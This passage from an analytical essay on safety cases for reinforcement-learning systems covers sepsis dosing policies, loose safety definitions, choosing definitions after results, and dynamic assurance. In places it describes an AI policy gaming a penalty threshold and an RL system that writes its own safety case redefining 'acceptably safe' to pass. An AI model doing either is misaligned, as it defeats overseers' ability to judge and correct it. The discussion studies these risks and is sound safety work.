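| Patients with a sudden change, of 2,160 | 60 (3%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (8%) |
| Share of the time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated total reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The fall from 35% to 8% is large, and it shows that a hazard analysis can change what a policy recommends. But the revised policy also lost about three quarters of the original's estimated 3.74-point advantage over the doctors. Neither the gain nor the loss is certain, because Jia and colleagues could not ethically try the policies on patients and the estimates come from a model fitted to old records.

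The count depends heavily on where the threshold lies. The middle values of the five vasopressor levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from zero to the top level, a change of 0.786, counts as sudden, but a jump from the lowest dose to the top level doesn't, although the change of 0.746 is 95% as large. A policy could therefore avoid the penalty by recommending the lowest dose for one step before the full dose. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, because Jia and colleagues found the new recommendations much smoother overall, but the count alone could not show whether it did.

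The requirement sets no numerical limit. Jia and colleagues judge that the modified policy meets it, yet the policy makes sudden changes for nearly three times as many patients as the doctors do. The policy would have failed a limit of twice the doctors' rate but passed a limit of 10% of patients. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, word the requirement even more loosely, asking for sudden changes "closer to clinician policy". A fall from 35% to 34% would literally satisfy that wording.

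The safety case's top goal is that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment "is controlled". The team marked most of what the case omits, using diamonds to show that the fluids and five of the six vasopressor hazards are undeveloped. A policy that gave every patient the same wrong dose would do perfectly on the one hazard the team developed.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used a broader definition for a related system, the AI Clinician. They chose four situations: two in which a patient with low blood pressure gets too little treatment, one in which a patient with high blood pressure gets the maximum vasopressor dose, and one in which a patient who already has too much fluid gets the maximum fluid dose. They then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever one of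 these occurred.

Doctors had made decisions classed as unsafe at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate, such as not treating low blood pressure in dying patients. About seven in ten of the doctors' unsafe decisions left low blood pressure largely untreated, so this problem affects the largest category of them. The study did not assess whether patients would have done better.

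Sudden dose changes are not among the four situations. The two definitions can even conflict. If a patient with high blood pressure is on the maximum dose, stopping the drug at once would resolve one of Festor and colleagues' situations but create the hazard that Jia and colleagues tried to remove. Lowering the dose in steps could satisfy both definitions, but only a team that had both would know to look for such a solution.

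### Choosing the definition after the results

Mistakes in a system's safety requirements can matter more than mistakes in checking that the system meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. This supports defining safety carefully, although verification mistakes may matter more in RL than in aviation, because engineers can verify a learned policy much less thoroughly than flight software.

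UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", and it also defines "acceptable" by reference to the safety case. Koopman and Widen point out that this gives the people who write the safety case a good deal of latitude, since the same people define safety and argue that the vehicle meets the definition.

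A team that defines safety after seeing its test results may choose the definition to fit them. For the delivery vehicle, the team could redefine the limit of 20 steps as an average, or exclude starts near the obstacle from the operating conditions, so that the failures no longer count. Even an honest choice can mislead. Suppose a team considers five reasonable definitions, and an unsafe policy has a 10% chance of passing the test for each by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

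UL 4600's approach also has advantages. A shuttle on a closed campus and a lorry on a motorway may need different definitions, and a standard that imposed one on both could suit neither. The standard supplies long lists of issues for authors to consider, and an assessor can at least challenge a definition written into the case. Most of the danger would disappear if authors had to date the definition before the final tests and get independent approval for it.

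Engineers often discover what they should have required by looking at results, so a strict rule of "definition first" would be unrealistic. McDermid and Jia describe how measuring the original sepsis policy revealed its sudden dose changes and led to new safety requirements. This was a good use of the results because it made the policy harder to approve. But results that suggest a requirement are weaker evidence that a system meets it. The team measured the original and modified policies on the same 2,160 patients. Reusing the patients matters little when the rate of sudden changes falls from 35% to 8%, but it could mislead if the improvement were small.

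### Changing the definition in use

A more basic objection is that no definition will stay right for a system's whole life. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) want engineers to keep the safety case up to date with indicators of how safely the system is performing. On the traditional view, as they describe it, an argument that needs updating once the system is in service was invalid to begin with. Denney, Pai and Habli had introduced dynamic cases in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), and Bragg and Habli recommend them for RL. Such a case should include continual recalculation of how confident its owners can be, a more formal argument, and a division of work between people and software. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* applies the approach to systems that rearrange themselves, and breaks the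 case into modules so that software can recheck the assumptions made at design time.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give another reason to keep safety cases current. When an organisation builds on another company's AI model, that company may replace the assessed version without notice. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but a robot maker that bought its policy from a supplier could face the same problem.

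A dynamic safety case still needs a definition, because engineers can change either its evidence or the limit it sets on harm. Suppose a case claims that a fleet injures at most one person per million trips, and field records show two. If the engineers add those records to the evidence, the claim is false and they have to fix or restrict the fleet. They could instead raise the limit to three, which would make the claim true again without making anyone safer. There may be good reasons to change a limit, for example if injuries turn out to be much milder than expected. The people who accepted the old limit should then learn what changed and why, and the engineers should reassess all the old evidence against the new limit.

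Openly revising a definition is different from leaving it vague. Going from one sepsis hazard to four was a revision, since readers can see what Festor and colleagues counted and repeat the count with other thresholds. "Close to clinician practice" is vague, since only a complete failure would clearly contradict it. A vague claim may seem to adapt well to new evidence because it ruled out so little in the first place.

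Bragg and Habli also raise the possibility that an RL system could write its own safety case as it learns, which they call "highly contentious". A system that could edit the context boxes could easily meet the definition of "acceptably safe" by changing it. If software is to update the case at all, it should update the evidence and leave the definition to people.

### Hard limits and recovery in one case

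One safety case can combine failure-centred and resilience-centred assurance, and Bragg and Habli's diagram partly does so. Its claim that the system's configuration is safe is mainly failure-centred, but it also claims that the system can reconfigure safely, which is about adapting. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to consider recovery as well as loss, both before and after a situation escalates. They recommend adding a guard, which does the same job as a robot's safety filter, for components that engineers cannot assure strongly.

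A natural way to divide a safety argument is to set hard limits for known hazards and make claims about recovery from the rest, and each part needs different evidence.

| Part of the case | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hard limits | A hazard analysis that explains each limit, a proof or test that the guard enforces it, and checks that the guard's model matches the real machine |
| Recovery | Surprise tests by independent testers, the time taken to notice trouble, and records of how often people or backups step in successfully |
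| The join between them | A rule for which gives way in a conflict, and tests of the handover |

The last row is easy to forget. A limit on dose changes protects most patients, but one whose blood pressure suddenly collapses may need a large increase at once. In the workflow of Jia and colleagues, the policy only advises, and a doctor can override it. The safety case also relies on alarms on the infusion pump and on nurses who query a doubtful dose. These are claims about how the whole system recovers, and they need their own evidence. Suppose the policy recommends a sudden and unwarranted change for 8% of patients. If doctors reject nine in ten of these recommendations, 0.8% of patients receive such a change. If doctors come to trust the policy and reject only half, 4% do, which is more than the 3% who had a sudden change when doctors decided alone. The workflow lets researchers measure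 how often doctors reject the policy's advice, because doctors write down their own recommendation before they see the policy's.

The two parts also differ in how well engineers can put a number on them. By Boole's inequality,

$$\Pr(\text{loss on a trip}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i + q\,(1 - r)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that known hazard $i$ gets past its limit and causes a loss, $q$ is the chance of meeting a disturbance that nobody foresaw, and $r$ is the share of those from which the system recovers without a loss. Engineers can estimate each $p_i$ before release, and surprise tests give a rough idea of $r$. They have little basis for estimating $q$. If $r$ is 99% and one trip in 1,000 brings an unforeseen disturbance, the second term allows 10 losses per million trips. If only one trip in 10,000 does, it allows one. Before release, an honest case can therefore claim only that the system usually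 recovers when something unforeseen happens, and has to leave open how often that will be. Records from use can supply the missing number, provided that somebody logs the surprises that ended well along with the accidents.
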